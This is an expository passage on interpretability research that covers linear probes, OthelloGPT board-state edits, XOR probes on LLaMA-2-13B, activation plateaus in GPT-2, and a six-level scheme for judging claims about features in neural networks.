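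Measurement and intervention are closely connected in the last layer. The model's preference for "queen" over "king" as the next word, measured as the logarithm of the odds, equals

a(x) · (w_queen − w_king)

where w_queen and w_king are the fixed output vectors for the two words. Reading along this direction gives the model's preference, and moving along it changes that preference. Raising the dot product by 0.69, for example, doubles the odds of "queen".

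The connection between the conditions can fail in an earlier layer. Adding αv to the activation a always raises the reading a · v by α‖v‖², but the change may not affect the output of the later layers. Lee and colleagues therefore consider Park and colleagues' account, which connects the conditions in the last layer, too narrow for a general definition.

OthelloGPT passed a test of whether it uses the directions that probes found in its intermediate layers. Nanda and colleagues added their probes' directions to the activation vectors to change a piece's owner, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

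| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Linear edit | Earlier non-linear edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a piece's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Remove a piece | 2.73 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

When "mine" and "opponent's" are edited directly, the model's moves change as they should, which provides the further support needed for the new labels. Nanda and colleagues made each edit by adding a vector at each layer, whereas the earlier method required several rounds of optimisation per edit.

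Late in the game, the model seems to use the board representation together with some other method. It often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could first read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may have a simpler method for positions with few empty squares. Editing the board representation still reduced the average number of errors in these positions from 1.99 to 0.11.

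### Probes for features nobody expects

Marks's experiments with XORs suggest that a successful probe is not enough to show that a model uses a feature. The data were true and false statements about the locations of cities, along with their negations. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B detected almost perfectly whether a statement either began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. This XOR has no obvious use in predicting text.

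The XOR of two features cannot come from adding up their separate readings, so the layer must contain something more. Marks considered whether this might be an accidental result of passing data through many non-linear layers, but rejected that explanation after repeating the tests on the copy with shuffled weights. That control is not decisive, because Hänni and colleagues proved that sufficiently wide random layers do represent XORs. Marks favored the explanation that the model computes many useful features, each slightly correlated with the AND of the two properties. A probe could add up these weak signals to obtain the XOR.

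The finding is less general than the post's title suggests. One commenter, using a different model and dataset, reached over 90% accuracy on the separate features but at most 75% on their XOR. When all four combinations of the features are equally common, 75% accuracy is not evidence that the model represents the XOR, because OR gives the same answer in three of them and is much easier to read. OthelloGPT looks like a counterexample. A piece's colour is the XOR of its owner and whose turn it is, both of which the model seems to track, yet linear probes for colour did little better than guessing.

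The number of dimensions in a layer also sets a mathematical limit on how many XORs can be linearly separable. N binary features have about 2^N XORs of two or more features. A proof in the comments, based on a theorem by Forster, shows that if every combination of the features can occur, a layer needs at least 2^(N/2) dimensions for all of these XORs to be linearly separable. With 5,120 dimensions, this is possible for at most 24 features, whatever the earlier layers compute. A language model that tracks thousands of features can therefore make only a small fraction of their XORs linearly readable.

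Unexpected XORs can also make a probe fail on new data. Suppose we train a probe for feature A on inputs where feature B is always absent. On these inputs, A and the XOR of A and B have the same value. If the layer represents both equally strongly, the probe will use both. When B is present, the XOR becomes the opposite of A, so the two contributions cancel and the probe is no better than guessing.

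A probe for truth that Marks trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's. Marks suggests that the model represents simple features more strongly than their XORs. The activations supported this: the directions with the most variance separated the simple features, and the XOR became visible only from the sixth direction onwards. Even so, a probe is safer to use if its training data varies as many other properties as possible.

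### Plateaus around activations

If a network computes with features in superposition, it may need to remove interference before it builds up, as Hänni and colleagues' error-correction layers do. Small disturbances to an activation vector should then have little effect on the output. The amount of noise that later layers can remove could also serve as a natural tolerance for the definitions.

In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel tested the prediction on the smallest version of GPT-2. They took activation vectors from an early layer, turned them in random directions without changing their length, and measured the change in the model's output. The output barely changed until the vectors had turned by about 40 degrees. They found no such plateau when they started from random vectors instead of real ones.

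Turning a vector by 40 degrees moves its tip by 68% of its length. In a 768-dimensional space, a change of that size in a completely random direction is spread over all the dimensions, so its component along any one read-off direction would typically be only about 2.5% of the vector's length. The 68% figure therefore does not mean that a feature's reading can be wrong by that much. To find the tolerance for a particular feature, one would have to disturb the activation vector along that feature's own direction.

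The plateaus also have explanations that do not involve superposition. Heimersheim acknowledged that GPT-2 might behave strangely on random vectors unlike any that occurred in training. A commenter argued that any network that works correctly and represents its features linearly would produce similar results, even one with no more features than dimensions. Such a network also has to give similar outputs for inputs that differ in unimportant ways.

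A second result from the same report has held up less well. Moving an activation vector towards another real one changed the output sooner than moving it in a random direction. This seemed to show that the model was especially sensitive to feature directions. After working with Lee on a better baseline, Heimersheim wrote that the choice of baseline might explain much of the difference.

*Characterizing stable regions* (2024) distinguishes these plateaus, or stable regions, from the regions in which a ReLU network computes a single linear function. The stable regions appear to be much larger and, unlike the linear ones, correspond to differences in meaning. *Activation plateaus* (2025) reports that as one moves gradually from the activations for one text to those for another, the activations in later layers may hardly change except for a sudden shift somewhere in the middle.

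In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activation vectors from SAE latents and found that these vectors lacked the plateaus that surround real activations. Either the artificial vectors combined latents in ways that real text does not, or the latents leave out something that the plateaus depend on.

### Six levels of claim

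All these tests produce evidence about features, but they support different claims. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels.

| Level | Claim | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a stated method that ignores the activations | Any probe that beats its baseline, including non-linear ones |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated class of decoder recovers the feature with an R² of at least 1 − ε | Probes that estimate the feature's value |
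| 3. Identification | A method recovers the feature vectors themselves, up to order, sign and scale | Planted features; agreement between SAE runs as a partial check |
| 4. Functional substitution | Replacing activations with reconstructions preserves the model's behaviour | The rise in loss with SAE reconstructions |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Edits to the Othello board, weekday circles and factual relations |
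| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of changes that researchers did not use to build it | New interventions, with the prediction made in advance |

A result can support one level without supporting those below it. SAEs trained with different random seeds can give similar reconstructions with different latents, which is evidence for level 4 but not for level 3. The XOR probes support level 1, and perhaps level 2. They provide no evidence for level 5, because Marks did not test whether the model uses the XORs. The plateau experiments did not change any named feature, so they do not show that any particular feature meets any of the levels.

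Probe accuracy does not determine whether level 2 is met either. Suppose a probe outputs only 0 or 1 and is right 99% of the time. Its R² is 0.96 if the feature is present on half the inputs, but about −0.01 if the feature is present on 1% of them.

The Othello experiments come closest to level 6. Researchers fitted the probes to ordinary games, yet the edits also produced the right moves on boards that no legal game could reach. But for many late positions, the moves appear in the model before the board state does. An explanation in which the model first computes the board state and then the moves is therefore faithful to only part of the model's computation, even though the features in that explanation are linearly readable and the model uses them.
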